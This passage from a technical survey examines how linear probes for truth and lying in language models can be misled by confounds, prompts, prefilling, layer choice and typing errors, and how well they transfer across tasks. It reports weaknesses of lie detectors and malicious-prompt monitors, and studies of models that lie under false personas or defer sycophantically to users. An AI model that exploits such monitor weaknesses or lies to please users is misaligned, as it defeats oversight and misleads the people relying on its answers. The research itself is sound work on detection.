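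Probes transferred poorly between the harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version itself. A probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. Surprisingly, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities.

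Poulis and colleagues interpret these results as a limit on truth directions. They argue that because truth can be decoded on the five-city task, the model can do the task, so inability can't explain the failed transfer. But an AUROC of 0.82 leaves a lot of room for error, and they didn't check how often the model gets the answer right. A model of this size may miscount when it has to count in a single pass through its layers. If so, its activations would often contain the wrong verdict, and even a perfect probe for the model's verdict would score badly against the correct labels. The harder statements are also longer, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge, so length could explain some of the decline.

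### Asking the model to judge

All the probes so far used bare statements. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and probed the final colon. For simple facts, the direction fitted with this request was almost at right angles to the one fitted without it. Probes fitted to bare statements lost much of their accuracy on the new format in some layers, and for counting tasks the loss was large throughout. Differently worded requests, however, gave similar directions.

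The request also improved some kinds of transfer. With it, probes trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 1.0 on facts about cities, up from 0.96. Probes trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred only weakly without the request, reached 0.96. In the Gemma models, transfer from counting to simple facts improved instead. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low in all four models with every prompt.

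Control experiments by Poulis and colleagues suggest that most of the change in direction depends on the word "Answer", after which the model is about to reply. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction was again close to that for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright", the direction still moved away, though less far. Marks and Tegmark had found that activations at the end of such a prompt already decode into words like "true". A probe placed there may be detecting the answer the model is about to give, whereas there is no such answer at the end of a bare statement. The change in direction therefore need not mean that the model represents truth differently when asked for a judgement. The improved transfer does seem to need the question, since neither the nonsense phrase nor a neutral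 request to read the sentence produced it.

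## How dataset design limits what a probe shows

Tests on negated statements showed that some probes had tracked the association between two names instead of truth. Such an association is a confound, a feature other than truth that correlates with the label in a dataset, so a probe can use it to predict the label. The score on the original dataset can't reveal a confound, because the confound and truth predict the same labels there. Researchers have to guess what the confound might be and then write data in which it and truth predict different labels.

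### Probable text

Language models learn to predict text, so their activations probably encode how probable a text is. True statements also tend to be more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of their statements and the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to them. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false.

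Marks and Tegmark built the "likely" dataset to find a direction for probability alone. It contains 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending with either the token the model ranked most probable or the one it ranked hundredth. The passages are fragments, such as a blurb for a market report on knitwear or a question about programming, so truth hardly applies to them. A probe trained on this dataset learns to distinguish probable endings from improbable ones.

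The probe was accurate on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability almost coincide. It did worse than chance on some other sets, especially where truth and probability are negatively correlated. It labels negated statements the wrong way round, as a probe for association does. For example, it labels "The city of Paris is not in France" true because the ending is probable.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent more than plausibility. Strictly, the result shows that the direction for probable text is not the direction for truth, and a particular truth probe could still rely on probability. Probability would be a useful signal for a probe trained only on affirmative city statements, where its correlation with truth is 0.85. Training on those statements and their negations together makes it much less useful. If the log-probabilities have the same average and spread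 in both sets, the correlation in the combined set is only (0.85 − 0.63)/2 = 0.11. A probe that relied on probability would then get most affirmative statements right and most negated ones wrong. Bürger and colleagues' general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both kinds, so it can't be tracking probability.

A false answer can also be the more probable one without the word "not". Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, wrote a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing. After sixteen rounds with mostly wrong answers, the wrong answer to the next question was more probable in every example. They scored both answers with a probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words, in affirmative and negated form. Its AUROC was 0.982 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.956 in Gemma 3 27B, but only 0.592 in Gemma 4 31B.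 But each question comes with a line headed "Factual assessment" that gives the correct answer, so a probe that only detected agreement with that line would also score well.

### Words that give the label away

The words in a dataset can be enough to predict its labels. To check for this, researchers train a word-only baseline, a classifier that uses which words a text contains instead of the model's activations. If the baseline matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents anything about truth.

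A careless choice of false statements is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a fifth of the cities in a dataset are in China, and the author picks wrong countries evenly from a list of fifty. "China" then ends 20% of the true statements and under 2% of the false ones, so a baseline that labels every statement ending in "China" as true is right more than 90% of the time. Marks and Tegmark choose wrong countries in proportion to how often each is the correct answer, which removes most of this cue. A little remains because a Chinese city can't get China as its wrong country. In the example dataset, "China" would end about 16% of the false statements, and the baseline would be right on 56% of the statements that end in "China".

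The number comparisons show that a baseline's accuracy can depend on whether it uses word order. Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" dataset has 1,980 statements, one for every ordered pair of different numbers from a set of 45. A baseline that ignores word order can't separate the true statements from the false ones, since "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and its reverse contain the same words and have opposite labels. A baseline that also uses each word's position can classify every statement correctly by subtracting the second number from the first, because the result is positive exactly when the statement is true.

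A linear probe trained only on "larger than" statements could classify them by subtracting one number from the other, even if the model never compared the two. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers linearly, so the probe could do this subtraction if the last activation holds both sizes. Adding "smaller than" statements prevents this, because the same weights then give the wrong answer half the time. Subtraction also cannot explain the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary.

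Many public datasets have problems of this kind. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B activations for a range of public safety datasets. On some, the AUROC was already near its ceiling with 32 labelled examples. On many, a word-only baseline could also predict the labels. Wu and Wei wanted to measure how a probe's error falls with more labels and larger models, but the error can barely fall when the AUROC is already near its ceiling.

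A probe that does well after few training examples isn't necessarily relying on a word cue, because some properties may be easy to read from activations. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that probes for harmful replies in Gemma 3 27B came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC after 80 examples. Three of the four test sets paired a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that only recognised the topic would have scored at chance on them. The two replies could still differ in vocabulary, so a word-only baseline would be needed to check whether word cues could explain the results.

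### What minimal pairs remove and what they leave

Wu and Wei built a dataset of minimal pairs, which are two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. In one pair, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps" is false. They made about 576,000 pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, covering 37 relations such as birthplaces and political parties.

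The person's name and the rest of the sentence appear once with each label, so they can't predict the label. The wrong answer for one person is always the right answer for someone else, so the answers also appear in both true and false statements. With only a few labels, probes on this data performed near chance.

Borrowing another person's answer to make a false statement can leave some cues in the data. Some answers may still be true more often than false, or the reverse, so frequency may help a little. A baseline that gives each word its own weight would detect this, but it can't detect association, which depends on the combination of a name and an answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell" probably occurs near "United States Army" in the training text more often than near "United States Marine Corps". Wu and Wei use one sentence template for each relation, so no statement appears together with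 its negation, and nothing in the data separates association from truth.

Pairs written by a language model bring a different risk, which is that the model may use the same word so often on one side that the word alone gives away the label. For a dataset of harmful requests, Wu and Wei had Claude rewrite each request and produce a harmless twin, with a median of seven words changed. For example, a request about printing "twenty pound" notes became one about "stage money" notes. Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing on one side and had later pairs use them on the other.

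### What the probe can memorise

A high score can also come from the probe's flexibility. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights and an adjustable cut-off can reproduce any labelling of 4,097 points, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. Marks and Tegmark's city dataset has 1,496 statements, so a linear probe could probably fit them perfectly even if the labels were random. Researchers therefore report scores on statements held back from training. But the held-back statements reuse words from the training statements, so a probe that has learned which words go with which label can use those associations on both sets.

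John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech, and gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For statements about cities, a researcher could toss a coin for each country, so that all statements ending in "France" might get one label and all those ending in "Japan" the other. The labels are unrelated to truth, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with each country. If the researcher tossed a coin for each statement instead, no probe could do better than chance on held-back statements, and the task would not measure memorisation.

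Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. With invented numbers for two probes on the same activations:

| Probe | Accuracy on truth | Accuracy on control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 62% | 32 points |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 97% | 91% | 6 points |

The network can learn almost any labelling of the countries, so its higher accuracy of 97% is weak evidence that truth is easy to read from the model's activations. The linear probe can memorise far less, so its 94% must come mostly from structure already in the activations. Low selectivity means that the network may have memorised some of the truth task, but doesn't prove that it did.

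Control tasks don't rule out the other confounds. A probe that tracks association instead of truth would still have high selectivity, because it would do badly on the control task's random labels. Control tasks are also less important for a difference-in-means probe, which doesn't search for the weights that best fit the labels.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) show a related limit in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, which cites Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes can be accurate on random control tasks. They trained a linear probe to predict whether Gemma 3 4B had answered a question correctly, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The probe kept 4 to 10 of the 348,160 neurons, depending on the dataset. On biomedical questions, its AUROC was 0.974.

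Of the 22 neurons that the probe selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron it left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and refitted the probe, two selections shared on average only 45 to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. With a different penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the most heavily weighted. When activations are this correlated, many sets of weights give nearly the same predictions. A high score then shows that the information is present, but not that the probe's weights are the only ones that can extract it.

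### Replies under a false persona

Training data for lie detectors often comes from telling a model to lie. A probe trained on this data may learn to recognise the instruction, or the reply's obedience to it, rather than lying itself. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this with personas that hold false beliefs.

Von Klinski and colleagues used fifteen personas, each set by a short system prompt, the text that gives a model its role before a conversation. One prompt is "You are a staunch flat-earther." Other personas include an astrologer, a medieval physician and a British wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each persona has roughly a hundred yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts, such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question twice, once in character and once as a "helpful assistant".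 The researchers kept the 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character, which gives 8,916 replies.

They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the assistant, even if the character would believe it, because the user sees the same falsehood either way. One could object that a model playing a character isn't lying, just as an actor reading a script isn't.

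In the models' own replies, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A probe could get a perfect score from the prompt alone. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both replies after the persona prompt. They prefilled the true reply, inserting it as if the model had written it.

They tested eight older probes, an adaptation of one of these and a new probe of their own. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The plain-statement probe is the one from the quiz, trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words. The chat version uses the same statements as replies in a conversation and reads the activation at the token that ends the reply. Andy Zou and colleagues' probe compares activations on true scientific statements after instructions to be honest and to be untruthful. Alan Cooney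 and colleagues' probe follows each reply with the question "Did you lie?" and reads the activation at the model's answer. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave's probe uses truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt. The table gives the AUROC for these and the new probe, averaged over the fifteen personas.

| Probe | Llama 3.3, own replies | Llama 3.3, prefilled | Gemma 3, own replies | Gemma 3, prefilled | Gemma 4, own replies | Gemma 4, prefilled |
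|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| Statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.215 |
| Zou | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.931 | 0.547 |
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.962 | 0.595 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.955 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.988 |

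On Gemma 3, the Zou probe scores 0.982 when true and false replies follow different prompts, the best score on the models' own replies, but only 0.201 when they follow the same prompt. Its training data explains much of this drop. The training statements are all true and only the instruction varies, so the probe's direction separates two kinds of prompt. When the prompt is the same, that difference disappears, and the probe instead seems to give higher honesty scores to replies that go along with the persona. Those are the false replies, so it ranks true and false the wrong way round.

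The Cooney probe may instead have fallen from a perfect score to 0.171 on Gemma 4 because the model answered "Did you lie?" in character. A model playing a flat-earther might deny having lied when it said the Earth is flat, and say it lied when it gave the correct reply. The probe's output would then reflect the character's judgment of whether it had lied.

Prefilled text could disturb a probe for reasons unrelated to truth, because the model wouldn't have written it. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this on Llama by placing both replies after the assistant prompt instead of the persona prompt. The average AUROC over all ten probes was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the persona prompt and 0.778 for the models' own replies. The Cooney probe's AUROC rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Prefilled text alone therefore doesn't explain the failures.

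The plain-statement probe does about equally badly with and without prefilling, so the prompt isn't the cause. The choice of token mattered more here than the wording of the data. On Llama, with the same training statements, reading the activation at the end of the reply instead of at the statement's last token raised the probe's AUROC on the models' own replies from 0.628 to 0.900.

### Compliance and private beliefs

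The persona data varies several things at once, so von Klinski and colleagues wrote smaller tests that each target one confound. The compliance test separates truth from obedience to instructions. In one example, the model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks that rule, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it.

On Llama, eight of the nine older probes scored below chance. The plain-statement probe had an AUROC of 0.070, and the Cundy and Gleave probe had 0.032. The exception was a probe that also ranked the models' own persona replies backwards. Results were less uniform on Gemma. The Cundy and Gleave probe scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4, while the Cooney probe scored 0.625 on Gemma 3 and 0.990 on Gemma 4.

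It is surprising that a probe trained on bare statements about cities would track compliance, since its training data contains no instructions. The test may partly measure token probability, because a bracket of the wrong shape is improbable after such an instruction and the plain-statement probe reads the activation at that token. The low scores show that the probe ranks replies by something other than correctness, but not that it ranks them by compliance in general.

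The test for persona belief uses a character who privately believes something false, such as Nora, who thinks 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves open whether the reply should agree with her. The chat version of the statement probe had an AUROC of 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. The same recipe is unlikely to find Nora's opinion in one model and the truth in the next. The test has only 200 examples, all written to a fixed pattern, so the probe's scores on them can easily shift together, and an extreme AUROC is weaker evidence than it would be on varied data. The Cundy and Gleave probe scored 1.000 on all three models.

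Von Klinski and colleagues propose a competing probe, so they are not neutral judges, although one of them, Lennart Bürger, also co-wrote *Truth is Universal*, on which one of the older probes draws. They add a third kind of training example to the affirmative and negated statements. The model receives an instruction such as "always answer with No" and a question whose true answer is yes, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, labeled only by whether they are factually correct. The probe passes the compliance test with AUROCs of 1.000, 0.988 and 1.000. They concede that this is unsurprising because the training data contains the same conflict.

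The persona data is better evidence for this probe, which never scores below 0.900 there. But even that test resembles the probe's training data, because truth conflicts with obedience in both the prefilled replies and the training examples. On Gemma 3, the older Cundy and Gleave probe does better on prefilled replies, scoring 0.934 against 0.900. Its 129,776 training replies include truthful and dishonest versions for the same prompt, so the probe can't predict the label from the prompt alone. The two most robust probes were thus both trained on data designed to remove a shortcut.

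Neither result shows that all the shortcuts are known. On Gemma 4, the Cooney probe passed the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the prefilled persona replies. The new probe also scored only 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3, perhaps because the training text describes his world in such detail that its fictional facts mix with real ones.

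### Gold labels and the model's own judgement

A gold label records whether a statement is true according to a reference such as Wikidata, but the model may judge the statement differently. If a model would judge 850 of 1,000 statements correctly and a probe is also right on 850, the probe could be matching the model's judgement on every statement, or it could be tracking the truth with some errors. Checking the probe on the 150 statements the model gets wrong would distinguish these cases, because a probe that always matches the model's judgement is wrong on all of them.

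A probe trained on gold labels can outperform the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues traced much of this gap in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to calibration and labelled examples. The probes were better calibrated, so when they gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. They had also learned from many labelled questions, while the models had to answer without any examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on true question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and by 4.0 on a set of true and false claims. On a third set, the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead. The labels had evidently taught both the probe and the retrained model something about the task, so a probe's advantage doesn't by itself show that the model knew better than it said.

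Researchers can reduce the mismatch by keeping only questions the model gets right. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five of the assistant's replies to each question and dropped the questions where its answer conflicted with the facts.

Wu and Wei used a weaker filter for a dataset in which an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim. They kept a pair of statements only if Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, judged both correctly. Of the roughly 576,000 pairs, 71,708 passed. Random guessing would get both statements right in a quarter of pairs, so many of the 71,708 may have passed by luck. Passing the filter is also little direct evidence that the larger models and other families they probed with the same data would judge the statements correctly.

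Cavus and colleagues took the labels from the model's behaviour. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. This doesn't isolate firm false beliefs, because ten wrong answers can be ten different guesses.

If a dataset contains only statements that the model judges correctly after filtering, truth and the model's judgement give the same labels, so no score on that dataset can show which of them a probe tracks. Telling them apart requires statements on which the model is consistently wrong in the same way.

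### Near-copies in the test data

A random split can put nearly the same statement in both the training and the test data. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of each dataset and, when testing on the same dataset, used the rest. For a test statement in the city dataset, the other statement about the same city is in the training data about 80% of the time. This does no harm because the two statements have opposite labels, so a probe that memorised the label for each city would get the test statement wrong. The overlap is a problem when a dataset contains several wordings of the same statement with the same label. If a test statement has four other wordings, the chance that at least one of them is in the training data is $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%. The probe can then classify the statement correctly because it resembles a training example, even if the probe has not learned to detect truth.

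Holding out whole groups prevents this. Wu and Wei never let a relation appear in both the training and test data, so a probe tested on burial places, for instance, was not trained on any statements about them. Checkervarty found no near-duplicates between the machine-written training conversations and the test conversations.

A probe can score much higher on a random split than on datasets held out of training. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 29 public datasets. With random splits, its AUROC was 0.998. When they held out one dataset at a time, the AUROC of five probe designs was between 0.81 and 0.92. Under a random split, a probe can learn to recognise each dataset, which is nearly enough to classify its prompts if most of them are malicious or most are harmless. Most transfer results for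 truth probes avoid this problem because the test statements come from other topics.

### Layers chosen on the test data

Researchers who try a probe at every layer and report the best test score overstate its accuracy, especially when the test set is small. On 100 statements, a probe that guesses at random scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of five points. The best of 32 such scores averages about 60% if the layers vary independently. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results. With 1,500 statements, it is under three points even if the layers are independent.

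More seriously, reporting only the best layer for negated statements can hide a reversal like the one Poulis and colleagues found in early layers. Choosing that layer also requires labelled negated statements, which aren't available when a probe is used on statements whose truth is unknown.

Von Klinski and colleagues chose layers using held-back training data, taking the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. This rule picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama for two probes by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, so von Klinski and colleagues used a separate role-play dataset to choose later layers for them, which favored the probes. With the later layer, one probe's AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.862 on the model's own replies. On prefilled replies, its AUROC was below chance at both layers, so the choice of layer doesn't explain that failure.

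The same caution applies to the sign of a direction, since reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. The other Goldowsky-Dill probe, which compares the answers "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.196 on Llama's own replies and 0.956 on the compliance test. Reversing it would give 0.804 and 0.044. Neither sign gives good scores on both tests, but choosing the sign separately for each test would make the probe appear to succeed on both.

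### Typing errors

Most test statements lack the typing errors that are common in real messages. David and colleagues added about three such errors to each prompt for their malicious-prompt probe, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a full stop in place of a question mark. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in clean text but only 85.4% with the errors. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9925.

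The two measures diverge because the AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average, but a monitor has to work at those rates. A probe can therefore have an almost perfect AUROC and still miss one malicious prompt in seven at those rates.

A single wrong letter mainly affects nearby activations. Across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, it rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of the effect remained about ten tokens later. A probe that reads the end of a message is therefore most affected by errors near the end. When David and colleagues appended a short fixed text after the message and read the activation there, the loss from errors fell from 12 points to 0.6. Training the probe on text with errors still left a loss of 3.7 points.

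The detection results cover only one model and concern malicious prompts, not truth. But truth probes usually read the activation at the final full stop, so they probably have the same weakness. Testing them only on error-free statements about cities would never reveal it.

For each design choice, the table lists the threat it brings, a check for that threat, and the claim a probe can still support if it passes the check.

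| Design choice | Threat | Check | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements only | Association or probable text predicts the label | Test where these conflict with truth, as in negated statements | The direction separates true from false whether or not the statement is negated |
| True and false statements with different wording | Single words predict the label | Word-only baseline; minimal pairs | The activations hold information that the separate words don't |
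| A flexible probe | The probe memorises words | Control task and selectivity | The label is easy to read from the activations |
| Honest and dishonest replies after different prompts | The probe reads the prompt | Put both replies after the same prompt | The score depends on the reply |
| Training replies that are false only on instruction | Obedience predicts the label | Make the true reply break an instruction | The probe follows the facts when they conflict with that kind of instruction |
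| Gold labels | The model judges some statements differently | Score the statements that the model consistently gets wrong | The probe follows the truth, or the model's judgement, where they differ |
| Random split | Near-copies in training and test data | Hold out whole topics, relations or datasets | The probe works on new material of the kinds tested |
| Layer or sign chosen on test data | Inflated scores and hidden reversals | Choose on separate data; report every layer | The score is one that a user could get without test labels |
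| Clean text and AUROC alone | Typing errors push examples past the cut-off | Add errors; report detection at a fixed false-alarm rate | The probe tolerates the errors tested at that cut-off |

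## Transfer between kinds of truth and lying

Testing a probe on a new kind of truth, such as ethics when it was trained on geography, is harder than testing it on a new dataset of the same kind. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has one truth direction or a different one for each kind of statement. If there is only one, a probe trained on easy facts could detect lies that nobody has labelled. Otherwise, a user needs labelled examples of every kind of falsehood that might come up.

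### Forty datasets instead of one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of transfer in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They began by training probes only on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions for measuring a model's truthfulness. A logistic regression probe was right 82% of the time on held-out TruthfulQA questions, but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A difference-in-means probe averaged 51% on those eight. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

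They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, each with correct and incorrect responses. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested on eight datasets from the other three, which were short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on these held-out tasks.

| Model | Logistic regression | Difference-in-means | Asking the model | Probability of the answer |
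|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 69.24 | 70.47 | 64.76 | 60.92 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 72.57 | 73.88 | 72.65 | 66.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.15 | 77.11 | 59.10 | 64.30 |

For LLaMA2-7B-chat, the difference-in-means probe trained on multiple datasets scored almost 20 points higher than the version trained on TruthfulQA alone. The gain came from the variety of the training data, since accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The advantage over prompting the model to judge answers was large for Mistral-7B, a base model that does this poorly, but only 1.2 points for LLaMA2-13B-chat.

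Liu and colleagues interpret these results as support for a "universal truthfulness hyperplane", meaning one boundary between true and false for all tasks. Their probe takes the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, joined into one long vector, so it isn't a single direction in the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream scored at least three points lower. GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers, while the correct ones came from the original datasets, so a probe could partly be detecting machine-written text. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model with the test tasks included, it classified 99% of one set of news summaries correctly, which seems too high for fact-checking alone.

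### Negation, compound statements and questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, kept the training data simple and made the tests harder. They used the six topics from *Truth is Universal* and four kinds of probe: logistic regression, difference-in-means, a linear support vector machine (which finds the widest margin between the groups) and a small neural network. As a control, they also ran probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 on this copy, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the separation themselves.

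Bao and colleagues first trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its post-trained version. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negation because of the model rather than the probing method.

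The trend is plausible, but the choice of layer may account for part of it. Bao and colleagues used the layer with the highest ratio of separation to spread, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer, so a different layer might have worked for some of the topics that failed.

Next, they trained probes on all the single statements and tested them in Llama-3.1-8B on pairs joined by "and" or "or". Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic, though scores were lower for "or" on animals, chemical elements and Spanish words. The threshold of 0.5 is too low here, because a probe can exceed it without combining the two halves. Suppose the halves are true or false independently and the whole statement is true half the time. A probe that classified only the second half, but did so perfectly, would have an AUROC of 0.79 for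 both "and" and "or". Since its score is the same for both, such a probe doesn't explain why "or" is harder, so the model may indeed process disjunctions less well.

Probes trained on single statements also worked on questions with answers. Bao and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, and on MMLU, making three of the five examples wrong had almost no effect. Probes trained on MMLU itself mostly had lower AUROCs there than those trained on plain statements. The statement-trained probes also transferred to questions about a supplied passage and to article summaries, where "true" means faithful to the text rather than to the world.

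Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's own TriviaQA answers, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It follows that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, but also that the probe accepted nearly two thirds of all the wrong answers.

### The case for many directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred between three sets of general factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology questions or mathematics problems.

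Azizian and colleagues explain the failures with geometry. The cosine similarity of two weight vectors is

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A \rVert\,\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine similarity between the probes' vectors was below 0.5, which the study calls near-orthogonal. Across pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and how well probes transferred was 0.59. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even smaller cosines for two exams and TruthfulQA, with none above 0.31 in five models with up to 8 billion parameters.

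It is misleading to call a cosine of up to 0.5 "near-orthogonal". Activations in this Qwen model have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in absolute value. Even a cosine of 0.2 is therefore far larger than expected by chance.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most entries a weight of zero, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different entries. This is weak evidence, because Cavus and colleagues found that refitting a sparse probe to the same task also changes many of the neurons it selects.

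The tests with held-out tasks are more persuasive. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh. Whichever task they left out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that task. A mixture of sixteen small neural networks did no better than a linear probe. With the default cut-off, probes on an unseen task classified 34% of wrong answers as correct on average. The strictest cut-off reduced this to 9%, but the probes then classified only 24% of the correct answers as correct.

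### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right. They think that some directions work for nearly every kind of truth, some for a few kinds and some for only one. Their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five sets of statements:

| Truth type | Example of a true claim |
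|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" as a verdict on a described action |

The first four sets have about 1,200 claims each, written by Gemini 3 Pro and checked by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing benchmark.

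Two further sets concern lying. One covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions with no context, then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. They labelled a reply a lie if the model switched from its original answer to a different one that the user favoured. They paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question and biography, except that the user favoured the model's original answer and the model gave it again. The model agrees with the user in both replies, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

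In the expectation-inverted set, true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. A probe would have an AUROC of 0 on this set if it perfectly tracked the facts, and 1 if it perfectly tracked whether a statement fits the instruction.

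Probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. On the two lying sets, however, these probes scored only about 0.55. In the other direction, a probe trained on sycophancy scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and one trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together, including three older tests of deception, did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

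The good transfer among the truth types may be partly an artefact. Ying and colleagues asked Gemini to turn true claims into false ones and suggested adding "not" as one method. In all four machine-written sets, "not" is therefore probably more common in false claims than in true ones, and a probe that used it would transfer between them. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among the five types, which raises those scores a little.

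The sycophancy labels face a different objection, that the model may not be lying when it defers to a professor. It changed its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when it was less confident, so it may have been persuaded. If so, a probe for factual truth should treat both replies alike. Ying and colleagues got the same results when they kept only questions on which the model's first answer was confident, or only those on which it was correct. This weakens the objection, but even a confident model could defer to an expert. The sycophancy probe does separate the two replies, so their activations must differ, perhaps because only one reply contradicts the model's first answer.

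### What the joint probe has to track

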